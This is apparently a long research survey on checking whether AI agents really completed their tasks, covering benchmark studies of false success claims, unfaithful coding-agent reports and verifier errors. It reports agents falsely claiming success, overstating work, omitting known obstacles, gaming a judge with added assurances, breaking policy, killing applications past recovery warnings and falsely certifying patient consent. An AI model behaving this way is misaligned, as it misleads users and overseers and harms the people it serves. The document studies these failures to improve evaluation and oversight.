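The last three columns are shares of the failures. (Advani's text gives 48% for retail.) False successes were about 10% of all attempts in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecoms. There were 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. If every real success ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of the claims were false. If some did not, the share was higher. So claims in this benchmark were usually true, mainly because the agents usually succeeded.

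False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Advani read Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning and found that the model tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The telecoms figure may be low because the customer in that domain can also act on the system and check the result, so the agent may hear that a repair hasn't worked before it sends its last message. This fits the idea that an agent's reply depends on what it has observed. But Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis, and there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

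The phrase search can mislabel messages because it never compares them with the database. If a customer wants two orders cancelled and the agent cancels only one, "your order has been cancelled" is true of that order but still counts as a false success. A person who read 200 of the attempts in full agreed with 91.5% of the labels, which suggests that the search captures what most closing messages convey. The labels also rely on the benchmark's scoring, so if the benchmark wrongly failed a correct attempt, the agent's true claim would be counted as a false success.

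In AppWorld, Advani's second source, agents end by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a database, so no phrase search is needed. Separate tests check the state of the apps. Among 1,879 failed attempts with an explicit status, agents had marked 1,425 as "success", a false-success rate of 75.8%.

This high figure depends on which attempts Advani included. AppWorld's published results contain 8,190 attempts by four agent designs. Two of the designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times they wrote a status, so L was 1 and Advani left them out. The 75.8% comes from the other two designs, which sometimes wrote "fail". Advani also excluded these two designs' 1,042 attempts that stopped without a status. If all of those count as failures without a claim, the share of false successes among failures drops from 75.8% to about 49%.

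The same data show that a user could trust a reported failure much more than a reported success. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times (71%). They wrote "fail" 454 times, and all of those attempts had failed.

False success made up the largest share of failures with a status on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls, while those that reported failure averaged 37. The rate also varied by app, from 65.2% for the shopping app to 94.5% for the music app. Advani suggests that a failed order or payment is harder to miss than a failure in a task that mostly involves reading.

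The AppWorld models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are much older than current agents. The tau2-bench models are newer but also have successors. Both benchmarks keep their state in service databases, which agents reach through a fixed set of calls. An agent that works on files can often open its own output before replying, which may make false success rarer, though errors in its tasks may also be easier to miss. The study shows that false success can be common among agents that otherwise do well, but it doesn't give a rate for agents that work on files.

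### Asking another model to read the trajectory

A harness could have a second language model read the trajectory and judge whether the agent's reply is true. Advani tested five such judges on 295 attempts from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating for that verdict, and Advani converted the two into a suspicion score.

Judges were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

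The best score from any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's last message. The same judge scored 0.576 with the message included, so the agent's summary seems to have made the judge's verdicts worse. Adding the full task specification raised the score from 0.576 to 0.632. GPT-4o never scored above 0.545.

The judges seem to have relied heavily on tone. Three of them scored confidently worded attempts 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than attempts with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

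Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this figure is weaker evidence against the judges. That test compared false successes with honest failures, so every attempt in it had failed. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have given every attempt the same verdict and scored 0.5.

A much simpler method did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in labelled attempts, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. If staff reviewed the 10% of attempts that one of these classifiers ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking, but half of the flagged attempts would be false alarms. The AUROC also fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when the classifiers were trained on airline tasks and tested on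 retail ones, or the reverse. The classifiers detect wording that tends to appear in false successes in one setting, without checking whether the task was done. Advani recommends using them to choose which attempts a person should review, and checking the environment directly where more is at stake.

All of these judges worked from text. A judge that can inspect screenshots or files has better evidence and makes different mistakes.

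### What coding agents report about their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. A work report is the agent's account of what it has done so far. A claim in it is unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it, or if it goes beyond what they establish.

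To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 reports that described work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier messages and tool results, and another checked the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They later tested a detector on 2,356 of the claims, and its published error rates imply that about 480 of these, or one in five, were unfaithful.

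A separate collection of 339 claims shows what kinds of unfaithful claim users catch. In each case, the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it.

| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|
| Overstates what the work achieved | 69.3% |
| Misreports an action, a number or the result of a check | 13.3% |
| Gives an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule | 12.4% |
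| Credits work or evidence to the wrong place or version | 8.3% |

(Some claims belong to more than one kind.)

The 37.24% is the share of randomly sampled reports that were unfaithful, including ones that no user ever questioned. The 69.3% is the share of individual claims, all already known to be faulty, that overstated success, so it can't be applied to the 162 unfaithful reports. Users probably notice overstated success more easily, because the program fails when they run it, whereas a wrong explanation of a bug may go unnoticed.

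The 37.24% isn't a rate of false success either. In one session, the agent created four to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. A verifier that reads the final state would find no fault with the files, because only the reported count was wrong.

The agents that made overstated claims had often done real work, but less than they reported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request (the proposal to add the changes to the project) was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request hadn't changed. A verifier that only ran the tests would also have wrongly counted the task as done. The state to check here includes the pull request on the server as well as the files on the agent's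 machine.

In another session, the agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation with a simulated client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test result and said that it hadn't yet checked startup in the real program.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. A few cases took far longer, which raised the average time to 12.7 minutes.

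SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the rates may differ inside companies. The researchers left claims unresolved when they couldn't settle them from the records, and some of those claims may have been false.

Their detector, built with GPT-6 Astra, did much better than the judges in Advani's study, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. It splits a report into separate claims and compares each one with the trajectory. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. So a newer model with a narrower question can judge a trajectory more accurately, and 0.65 isn't a general limit for language-model judges. But the detector has access only to the agent's records. If a script printed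 "5 rows written" and the agent never opened the file, the detector might accept the claim that five rows were written even if the file was empty.

### Agents that report accurately

Someone could accept all this and still argue that the problem will disappear as agents improve. An agent that opens the finished sales report and counts the rows before replying has already done a small check of its own. If nearly all of its claims are true, a second check adds little.

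Some evidence for this comes from *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or passing an object from one arm to the other.

The agent writes code to move the arms and sees the scene only through cameras. It can end an attempt by stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden verifier then determines whether it did. Each of the nine agents made 75 attempts, and the table shows the three most successful agents.

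| Agent | Claimed success after succeeding | Claimed success after failing | True claims of success | Success rate by its own claims | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54 of 55 | 3 of 20 | 54 of 57 (95%) | 76% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 36 of 37 | 13 of 38 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 11 of 41 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 55% | 45% |

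An agent that always claimed success would get a perfect result in the first column, so the three agents' high results there are less informative than their claims of success after failures. Astra made few such claims, so its L is about 6.5, compared with roughly 3 for the two versions of Opus 5. Scoring the agents by their own claims would overstate Astra's success rate by 3 points and that of Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness by 16, reducing Astra's lead over that version from 24 points to 11.

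Astra's 95% rate of true claims also depends on how often it succeeds. If it completed only a fifth of a harder set of tasks and reported its results in the same way, about 62% of its claims would be true.

The samples are small, and Astra's rate of false claims is based on only 20 failures. Many failed attempts also ended at a time or tool limit before the agent could make any claim. The same models might report more accurately on the sales task, since reading a file may be easier than judging from a camera image whether an object is in the right place, but no result here measures that.

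Newer models don't always report more fully. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which covers how models report obstacles to their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI found both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports.

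A reply can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. If `sales_feb.csv` were unreadable, an agent could merge January's three rows and truthfully reply that the sales report is in `output`, but the user would assume that February is included. OpenAI compared the new models with an earlier one, so its finding shows that omissions became more frequent in those tests, but not how frequent they are in ordinary work.

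Accurate replies are useful because most everyday requests have no verifier, which leaves the user little else to go on. But the evidence that Astra's claims are mostly true comes from comparing them with a hidden check of the workspace's state. Without such a check, nobody could tell an accurate agent from one that only sounds confident.

The replies might also become less accurate if they determined the score, because an agent in training would then score as well for claiming success as for achieving it. Yang and colleagues describe a related case from other researchers' work on Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. During training, the model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a language-model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

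### A separate score for the reply

Judging only the workspace also has a drawback. If `output` is empty, a check of the state gives 0 both to an agent that admits this and to one that announces a finished report, although the user would much prefer the admission. Bai and colleagues' formula, V(s0, sH, y), includes the reply, so a verifier can distinguish the two agents, but only if it contains a check that uses the reply.

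*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated homes on goals such as switching on a lamp. It measures the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal (W) and the share in which it also ended with a correct report (B). Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal but kept acting until it ran out of steps, without reporting that it had finished.

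B is still 0 whenever the agent misses the goal, even if the agent reports the failure honestly, so Chen and colleagues count false reports separately. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to make false reports, while InternVL tended to make none.

Yang and colleagues propose a test that holds the work fixed and varies only the report. Suppose the agent has merged January's rows but couldn't read February's file. Three replies are possible:

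- Overstated: "I have merged all the sales files."
- Faithful: "I have merged January's three rows, but I couldn't read `sales_feb.csv`."
- Over-hedged: "I can't confirm that any of the files were merged."

The task score should be the same in all three cases, and the reply score should be highest for the faithful version. The test includes the over-hedged reply because a score that penalised only false claims would favour agents that say as little as possible. A user who received the over-hedged reply might throw away three good rows.

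It is safer to report the two scores side by side than to add them together. An agent that does nothing and admits it has given a perfectly accurate reply. With Bai and colleagues' weights of 0.7 for code checks and 0.3 for the rubric, it would earn 0.3 if the rubric judged only the accuracy of the reply. Two separate scores give the four endings of the sales task four different results:

| Ending | Task | Reply |
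|---|---|---|
| True success | 1 | 1 |
| Underclaim | 1 | 0 |
| False success | 0 | 0 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 1 |

Scoring the agent's reply takes little extra work when the reply makes a definite claim. If the agent says that the report has five rows, the verifier can compare that number with the row count it has already taken from the file.

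## What the final workspace cannot show

A correct report in `output` is good evidence that the agent merged the right rows. But the shop owner who asked for it also expects the agent not to send the sales figures to a stranger, and nobody can tell from the report whether the agent did.

### Two runs with the same ending

Run A is the seven-step run of the sales task. Run B has the same seven actions, but after reading the two sales files, the agent also uploads both to a stranger's server. An upload copies files without changing them, so both runs end with the starting files plus the same five-row report. The agent also sends the same reply in both runs, and it doesn't mention the upload.

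The score V(s0, sH, y) depends on three things, and all three are the same in both runs. The two scores must therefore be equal:

(s0, sH, y) in run A = (s0, sH, y) in run B, so V in run A = V in run B

Improving V cannot change this while its inputs stay the same. The limit also applies to a language model that grades by reading the files and the reply. Its score may vary from one reading to the next, but any given score is as likely for one run as for the other.

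So V can test a requirement without error only if any two runs with the same s0, sH and y either both meet it or both break it. The requirement that the report hold the five correct rows satisfies this condition, because it depends only on the files. But V can't test without error the requirement that the sales files stay on the computer, because run A meets it and run B breaks it.

Suppose 100 attempts end exactly like run A, and 10 of them include the upload. A verifier that passes them all makes 10 false acceptances, and one that fails them all makes 90 false rejections. With these inputs, no verifier can average fewer than 10 errors.

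In practice, two such runs often don't end in the same state. An agent that emailed the files would leave a copy in the Sent folder, which is application data and so part of the workspace. Some shells also save a command history. These traces help only if the verifier reads them and the agent hasn't deleted them.

### Three ways to lose the evidence

| What happened | Example | Would a fuller record of the final state reveal it? |
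|---|---|---|
| A forbidden step | the agent reads a payroll file that the user told it not to open | no, because the file is the same afterwards |
| An effect outside the recorded workspace | the agent uploads the sales files | yes, if the record covered the other server |
| Temporary damage | the agent moves `costs.csv` and puts it back ten minutes later | no, because the file is back in place |

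A benchmark that simulates the mail server and other services can include them in the recorded state, so its checks can also cover the agent's effects outside the workspace. But a company whose agent works on the real internet can't take a snapshot of servers that belong to other people.

Forbidden steps include permitted actions taken in the wrong order. If an agent shares a patient's records and asks for consent afterwards, the final state contains both the consent and the shared records, just as it would if the agent had asked first. Temporary damage matters when another person or program uses the workspace before the damage is repaired. A program that adds up the costs while `costs.csv` is missing will produce a wrong total, and that total may end up somewhere the verifier doesn't check.

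Some harmful steps leave evidence in the final workspace. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent published a secret key that was still in the project at the end, so a check of the final state could find it. But a verifier that checks only the finished document could easily miss other steps. Another agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its document-recovery warnings to get past an unexpected prompt, and in about 14% of the tasks, agents extracted hidden application data.

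### How often correct outcomes hide broken rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks four times each. The researchers call an attempt a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark's own scoring but fails at least one of six tests:

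- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- Its statements about the policy were correct.
- It had done what it said it had done.
- The prices, dates and other data it reported matched the tool results.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

As in Liu and colleagues' product formula, a single failure reduces the stricter score to 0.

| Model | Domain | Original success rate | Success rate with all six tests | Share of successes that were corrupt |
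|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The last column is easy to misread because most of the tests concern what the agent told the customer. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks. Actions that broke policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Many of the other violations were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. False statements can harm a customer, but the 78% for Mistral is not the share of its successes in which it took forbidden actions.

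GPT-5 made all six judgements after reading the policy, the expected solution and the transcript. This meant it also judged its own attempts. People confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 assessments and about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline cases. These checks measure false alarms among the reported violations, so they can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The manual review also found faults in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act and some attempts succeeded by accident.

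*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) relies less on a model's judgement. Its 47 simulated cases come from the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, a patient needs a new walker, and the advocate has to find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker. A run passes only if the agent reaches every required outcome, has permission for each protected operation, uses only facts it has confirmed with a source, and takes no action the case prohibits.

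Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs in total. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs (46.7%), but they also followed every rule in only 667 of those (33.8% of all runs). The other 254 broke at least one rule. In 164 of them the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it took an action or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it took a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one fault.

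A program called the engine checks each operation when the agent attempts it, and no language model grades the run. But agents write their requests in ordinary language, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matches them to operations that the engine can execute. A wrong match could create a violation or hide one. The researchers tested this step on requests from known safe routes but didn't measure its accuracy on the agents' own requests. They also left 134 rules of conduct unscored because these require a judgement about the transcript. The engine detected no violations in the 667 runs, but the runs may contain violations that it can't detect.

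In one case that closely resembles runs A and B, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. The agent reached every required outcome in 16 runs, but in all 16 it falsely certified a patient authorisation on a consent form. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it. It had never asked the patient, but the form doesn't show this because the ticked box would look the same either way.

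Scoring only outcomes would also distort comparisons between models. Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 53.9%, a gap of 28 points. When the score also counts the rules, the rates fall to 52.5% and 46.1%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points.

The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. Among runs that reached every outcome, those with a violation took an average of 80 steps, compared with 56 for those without. Harder cases explain part of this difference, but when the same model had both kinds of run on the same case, the one with a violation was still six steps longer on average. Two models could usually follow the rules once the researchers gave them a safe route, and their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%.

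Some of the rules may be stricter than actual practice. Agents reached every outcome in 52 runs on seven hard cases, but none of those runs passed, almost always because the agent didn't ask for the same permission. A program confirmed that every case has a safe route, but no human advocates attempted the cases, so it isn't clear how many would have asked for that permission.

The rate of hidden violations depends on the list of rules as well as on the agents. The two studies' figures of 27% and 28% are close by coincidence, since violations in the first include wrong statements about baggage rules and those in the second include missing consent. SABench counted only unauthorised writes, and its rate on unambiguous tasks was far lower.

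### The case for scoring only the outcome

A verifier that scores the steps an agent takes can give good work a low score. Suppose its author turned run A into a list of required steps: list the folder, read both files, write a script, run it, read the report, delete the script. An agent that did the job with one shell command would miss most of these steps, although its report would be just as good. Bai and colleagues left the trajectory out of their formula for this reason. *OSWorld 2.0* likewise compares the final state with all of a workflow's checkpoints, in no fixed order, so that different approaches can earn full credit.

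*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its trajectory against them. In one attempt, a customer with seven flight reservations asked an airline's agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two and the benchmark gave it full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100.

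Some of the deductions were for breaking the airline's written rules. The agent told the customer that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", despite a rule against subjective comments, and four of its messages combined text with a tool call, which another rule forbids. Another deduction was for departing from a plan that a language model had predicted from the task, which included reading the reservations again after the cancellations. Rereading them would have been prudent, since a cancellation can fail without an error message, but the agent had never seen the plan, and both cancellations had worked.

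This objection applies mainly to lists of required steps. A prohibition, such as a rule against sending the sales files outside the company, fails run B but still allows every harmless way of doing the task. A rule about order, such as getting consent before sharing records, restricts the agent only where the order matters. The sensible approach is to score the result from the final state and check the agent's steps only against rules that the user or the organisation actually has.

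### A protected log

If the harness records each action and observation in a log, the state can include the log. Let ℓ_t be the log after action t, and o_t what the agent observed:

ŝ_t = (s_t, ℓ_t), where ℓ_0 is empty and ℓ_t is ℓ_(t−1) with the entry (a_t, o_t) added

The extended final state, ŝ_H, contains the whole trajectory. Run A's final state now has seven entries and run B's has eight, including the upload, so a verifier can score the runs differently. The proof above still holds, but it no longer applies to these two runs because their final states differ.

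The log has to be outside the agent's control. If any action in A could change old entries, an agent could delete the entry for the upload and make its run end the same way as run A. The harness should therefore keep the log on another machine or under another account.

The log also needs enough detail. If the agent puts the upload inside `merge.py`, the log of tool calls shows that it wrote and ran a script, but someone would have to read the code to find the upload. A log of network traffic would record the transfer directly. A snapshot after every action would show that `costs.csv` was temporarily missing, unless a single script moved the file and put it back.

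Vasudevan and colleagues grade their runs from the state of the simulated case and the engine's log. This works because every operation passes through the engine, which can identify the permission each one needs. But the cases take work to prepare. The 47 cases contain 144 permissions and 76 rules about prohibited actions, and experts had to review the material behind them. An agent with a shell can take far more actions than anyone could list this way.

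A complete log also takes up storage and copies private data, including every sales row that the agent read. Its entries still need interpretation, because an email address alone doesn't show whether the recipient is a stranger or the shop's accountant.

### Checks on the trace

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on the state with checks on the trace, its word for the recorded trajectory. Its agents operate an Android phone by tapping the screen, running commands or calling tools on another computer. A typical request is to find a film in an app, look up more about it, write a summary and email it. The verifiers can check whether an email went to the right person, whether a file or calendar event exists, what a setting is, and which tools the agent called.

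Scoring for thirty exploratory safety tasks depends more directly on the steps the agent took. Each task is labeled as one the agent may do, must ask for confirmation before doing, or must not do automatically. The verifier checks whether the agent acted before the user confirmed, opened sensitive data it didn't need, sent information to the wrong people, or refused a request and then changed something anyway. An agent gets no credit for refusing at the end if it has already sent the message.

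These checks require a separate record for each way of acting. The harness keeps one trace for the main agent and another, with screenshots, for the program that operates the screen. Taps are harder to interpret than commands because their effect depends on what was on the screen. Checking that the agent called a particular tool prescribes one step, much as a list of required steps prescribes several. The agents may choose how to do each task, so this check is fair only if the tool is the only acceptable way to get the result.

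### Scored subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. In one task, the agent must produce a business review with a workbook, a written report and a presentation. The subgoals include creating the workbook, adding totals, inserting a chart and later putting that chart on a slide. Like other forms of partial credit, crediting each subgoal distinguishes an agent that fails at the first subgoal from one that fails at the ninth.

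A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reads the whole trajectory and decides which subgoal each step was for, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. To test such judges, the researchers had people label agents' trajectories step by step, which took more than 5,000 hours. The judge agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, nearly as often as independent human reviewers did (95.6%). It was much worse at judging progress, with an agreement score of 74.7 compared with 94.1 for people.

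Judging one attempt at every task costs about $250 with this model. The smaller GPT-5.6-Luna costs about $15, and its agreement on completed subgoals is 91.2%. A single request to the judge can include hundreds of screenshots, which only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle when the researchers tried it.

The method also limits the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals have to follow a fixed order. This excludes unrelated errands joined into one request, but also any job whose parts the agent could do in a different order. Each subgoal also names an application, so an agent could lose credit for getting the same result in another program.

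Subgoals show where an agent got stuck and how much effort it wasted. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. But an agent can complete every subgoal and still break a rule. If the subgoals of the sales task were to read the files, merge the rows and save the report, run B would complete them all.

A subgoal also counts as complete if any step completed it, even if the agent later undid the work. Suppose the agent saves the report and then deletes it while clearing away `merge.py`. Every subgoal still counts as complete, but the user has no report. Because subgoal scores can miss lasting damage like this, they can't replace a check of the final state, even though that check misses temporary damage.

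### When the user wants an answer

When the user asks how many lamps the shop sold in January, the right reply is "two", and the verifier has to recognise it. A simple search for the digit 2 would reject "two" and accept "12 lamps".

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent submit its answer as a table in a CSV file, which the harness can treat as part of the final state. It has 410 questions about collections of spreadsheets, databases, documents and videos. One asks which investment funds beat their benchmark and also triggered an alert, and the rule for the alert appears only in a video.

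A program then compares the table with a reference answer by fixed rules. It matches columns regardless of their headings or order, treats equivalent formats as equal, and checks row order only when it matters to the question. A missing or extra row makes the whole answer wrong. The best accuracy was 66.34%.

An answer in a file is easier to check but no more trustworthy, since an agent can write a wrong number in a file as easily as in a message. The verifier still needs the correct answer from another source, which in this benchmark is a database query. The format also suits only questions whose answer is a table. Someone asking about lamps, for example, probably doesn't want a CSV file.

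*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a fixed format inside the reply. In one task, the agent must use gift cards to buy everything on a shopping list while spending as little cash as possible. It must return the cash total and its choices as JSON, a text format with named fields. The verifiers check the answer and, where relevant, the simulated orders.

Requests for an explanation are harder to score. Suppose the user asks why February's sales were lower than January's. January's total was 265 and February's was 255. Both months included one desk at 180, but January also had two lamps worth 85 together, while February had a chair at 75. Code can check the totals, but it can't easily reject a reply that gives the right totals and then says sales fell because February is shorter. The explanation therefore needs a rubric and a judge that can see the sales files.

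### When the task is impossible

A task is impossible if no sequence of actions in A leads from s0 to a state that satisfies the instruction. The right final state is then often s0 itself. An agent that does nothing also ends in s0, so the final state alone can't show whether the agent recognised the problem or gave up.

*OSWorld* gives credit for declaring failure on its infeasible tasks, so an agent that declared failure on every task would score 8.1%, about two thirds of the best model's score in the original paper. Reporting feasible and infeasible tasks separately makes such an agent easy to spot. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that works from screenshots, does this for the Chrome tasks. The model earned 34.6 points on 39 feasible tasks and 6 on 7 infeasible ones, while an agent that always declared failure would have earned 0 and 7. With only seven infeasible tasks, though,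 one mistake changes the success rate on them by 14 percentage points.

Whether a task is impossible also depends on which actions the agent can take. An application's menus may lack a feature that a short script could provide. A verifier that accepts only a declaration of failure will reject an agent that finds this solution, so the author has to recheck tasks labeled impossible whenever the agent gets new tools.

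People and models both find it hard to judge whether a subgoal is feasible. In *OSWorld-Pro*, independent annotators agreed less about feasibility than about any other label, partly because an option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened menu. The annotators marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of their labels, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting. A judge that misses infeasible subgoals would tend to penalise agents that were right to stop. *OSWorld-Pro* therefore uses human labels to exclude infeasible subgoals from its main scores.

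The agents also differed in how long they kept trying. On infeasible subgoals, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8 and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7. Stopping early saves time but doesn't prove that the agent understood the obstacle.

To find that out, the verifier has to check the reason in the reply. Suppose both sales files are encrypted and the password isn't in the workspace. Full credit should require that the files are unchanged, that `output` contains no invented report, and that the reply identifies the encryption as the obstacle. Code can check the files, but a search for the word "encrypted" would reject a reply that calls them password-protected. Scoring would be easy if the harness had the agent choose a reason from a fixed list, but the agent could then use the list to work out what to look for.

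## How often verifiers are wrong

Some spreadsheet programs put an invisible marker at the start of every CSV file they save. If an agent saved the sales report that way, the code that compares its rows with the expected ones could read the marker as part of the first column's name, fail to find a column called `date`, and crash. The harness might then record a 0 even though all five rows were right. The recorded score therefore depends on how well a program or a model reads the workspace, as well as on whether the agent's work there was correct.

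### Two error rates

Let q be the share of attempts that really meet the instruction. The false-rejection rate, r, is the share of these correct attempts that the verifier fails. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the share of incorrect attempts that it passes. The recorded success rate is then

s = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct results (r) and accepts 10% of incorrect ones (a). The recorded success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the true rate even though one verdict in ten is wrong. The errors still distort comparisons. If two agents face the same error rates, the recorded gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − a, so a true lead of 10 points is recorded as 8.

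Auditors often check recorded failures and measure what share were really successes. That share isn't the same as the false-rejection rate, r, because it also depends on how good the agent is. The table assumes 1,000 attempts, a false-rejection rate of 5% and no false acceptances.

| True success rate | Genuine failures | Correct attempts that the verifier fails | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
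|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 31% |

The same verifier that was good enough for weak agents can therefore cause a large part of a strong agent's recorded failures.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 public attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They classified each attempt as a genuine agent failure, a correct result that the verifier had rejected, a broken task, or a case with too little evidence to tell. For genuine failures, they also diagnosed the cause.

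Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus a sample of 30 on which they agreed. The researchers settled disagreements between the groups by majority vote and kept the models' shared label for the other 46 attempts.

| Benchmark | Audited failures | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly scored |
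|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of 15.3% runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. False rejections made up 10.7% of the audited failures (6.7% to 16.6%) and broken tasks 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). The samples are too small to rank individual benchmarks. By the same method, OSWorld's interval runs from about 10% to 29%, and WorkArena's result of 0 of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

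In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier's text matching rejected the answer. AssistantBench runs agents on the live web, where one agent got a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The figures also depend on who labels the attempts. On the 104 shared attempts, the two human groups agreed 85.6% of the time. One group considered 20.2% of these attempts wrongly scored and the other 13.5%, compared with 13.5% and 7.7% for the two models. Most of these attempts were in the set because the models had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary attempts. The models also found fewer false rejections without the screenshots, with one finding 8 instead of 14 and the other 6 instead of 10.

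In the OSWorld audit, 8 in 57 recorded failures were wrong. At that rate, correcting the wrong failures would add between 5 and 6 points to an agent's recorded score of 60%. But Dong and colleagues audited no recorded successes, so their study can't show how many points of that score came from false acceptances.

### What it took to repair OSWorld

The OSWorld attempts in the audit came from OSWorld-Verified, so those errors remained after a large repair. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before it first released OSWorld in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, it collected more than 300 pieces of feedback, many of them from companies that train agents, and about ten people spent two months working through the feedback.

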